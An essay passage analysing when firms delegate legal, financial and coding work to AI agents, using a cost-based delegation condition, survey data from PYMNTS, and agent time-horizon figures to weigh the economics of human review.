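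Professional rules do not fully explain why lawyers use agents so little. By mid-2026, OpenAI's lawyers produced most of their AI output with Codex, while legal staff at other organisations hardly used it. Similar rules presumably apply to both groups, although a company's own lawyers may file fewer court documents than lawyers at law firms do. OpenAI's lawyers may also check everything Codex writes.

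Banks and insurers seem to adopt AI most where they can check the results. PYMNTS's *Financial Firms Put AI to Work Across 27 Tasks, Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 60 technology executives at large US companies. The survey covered 75 tasks, and at least half of the financial firms used AI for each of 27 of them, compared with 10 in health care. The most common use among financial firms was revenue recognition (deciding when to record income), at 65%, while 60% used AI for credit risk assessment and 20% for identity verification.

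PYMNTS attributes the pattern to clear rules, checkable data and measurable outcomes, which fits the revenue figure well. The size of the possible harm explains the pattern less well. Misjudging credit risk can be very expensive, yet 60% of firms used AI for it. Only 10% used AI for A/B testing, which compares two versions of something such as a web page, although the results are easy to measure and mistakes are usually harmless.

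The survey is also small. Every percentage PYMNTS gives for financial firms is a multiple of five, as it would be if only 20 of them took part. With a sample that size, a figure of 60% would have a margin of error of about 21 points. The survey covered whether firms used AI for a task, so its results cannot show whether the AI acted without approval.

### Independent agents in risky work, and costly code

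Driverless taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so the stakes explanation is wrong if it means that agents act alone only where mistakes are minor. The delegation condition allows for such cases, because a very high success rate can offset a very large loss. But almost any pattern of use would satisfy the condition for some values of p, d and L, so it explains little unless someone estimates those values before looking at how people use agents.

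Coding is a useful test because some of its errors are expensive. Suppose the $100 coding task changes how a shop's website takes payments, and a missed error would cost $20,000. With the same tests, the agent must now succeed 95.7% of the time, and a 16-hour horizon shrinks to about 27 minutes. But if the shop first releases the change to 1% of its customers and can withdraw it as soon as something goes wrong, the loss falls to about $200 and an 18% success rate is enough again. Limiting the damage from errors may therefore matter as much to software's lead as testing does.

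If that is right, people would supervise agents more closely when the agents change live systems than when they make small edits. But in Anthropic's scores, deploying bug fixes to live web applications rated higher for autonomy than making small changes to code. This may be because small edits usually follow direct instructions, which lowers their score whatever the stakes. A better test would compare how often programmers approve the same kind of change in a practice copy of a program and in the live version.

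### How better models relax the limit

A more reliable agent can satisfy the delegation condition even if the rules and the cost of errors stay the same. In the hypothetical legal filing, an agent with a 97% success rate is not worth using, but at 99% it is worth using without any check. An improvement of two percentage points could therefore move a law firm from not using the agent to using it unsupervised. Someone who saw only the change in use might think the firm had become less cautious.

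Longer horizons would have the same effect. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about what the best agents now have in software, the model predicts 97.6% success on tasks of about 32 minutes instead of 13 minutes. Reaching that success rate on one-hour filings would require a horizon of about 74 hours. If agents improved at legal work as fast as they recently have in software, where horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would go from 16 hours to 74 in about eight months, but nobody has measured how fast they are improving at legal work.

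Data on Anthropic's programmers provide some evidence of this process. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times a person intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The programmers may also have become better at giving instructions, and Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

Better models could also make supervision harder. One of METR's researchers expects that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. In the delegation condition, the success rate p would rise, but so would the review cost k, and the share of errors caught, d, might fall. If the law firm's review came to cost $60 and caught only 30% of errors, delegating with that review would pay only if the agent succeeded at least 98.9% of the time.

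Improving the check can help as much as improving the agent. If the lawyer's $40 review caught 95% of errors instead of 50%, the agent would need to succeed only 83% of the time. An agent with a 16-hour horizon could then take on filings of up to about 2 hours 40 minutes. With the original review, the agent would need a horizon about 12 times as long to take on filings of that length.

A rule that requires review, unlike a firm's own caution, keeps lawyers checking filings even when the firm would save money by stopping. If the law firm had to keep its $40 review, an agent with a 99% success rate would cost it an average of $65.50 per filing, compared with $50 without review and $100 by hand. The firm would use the agent for every filing, but a lawyer would still check each one until the rule changed.
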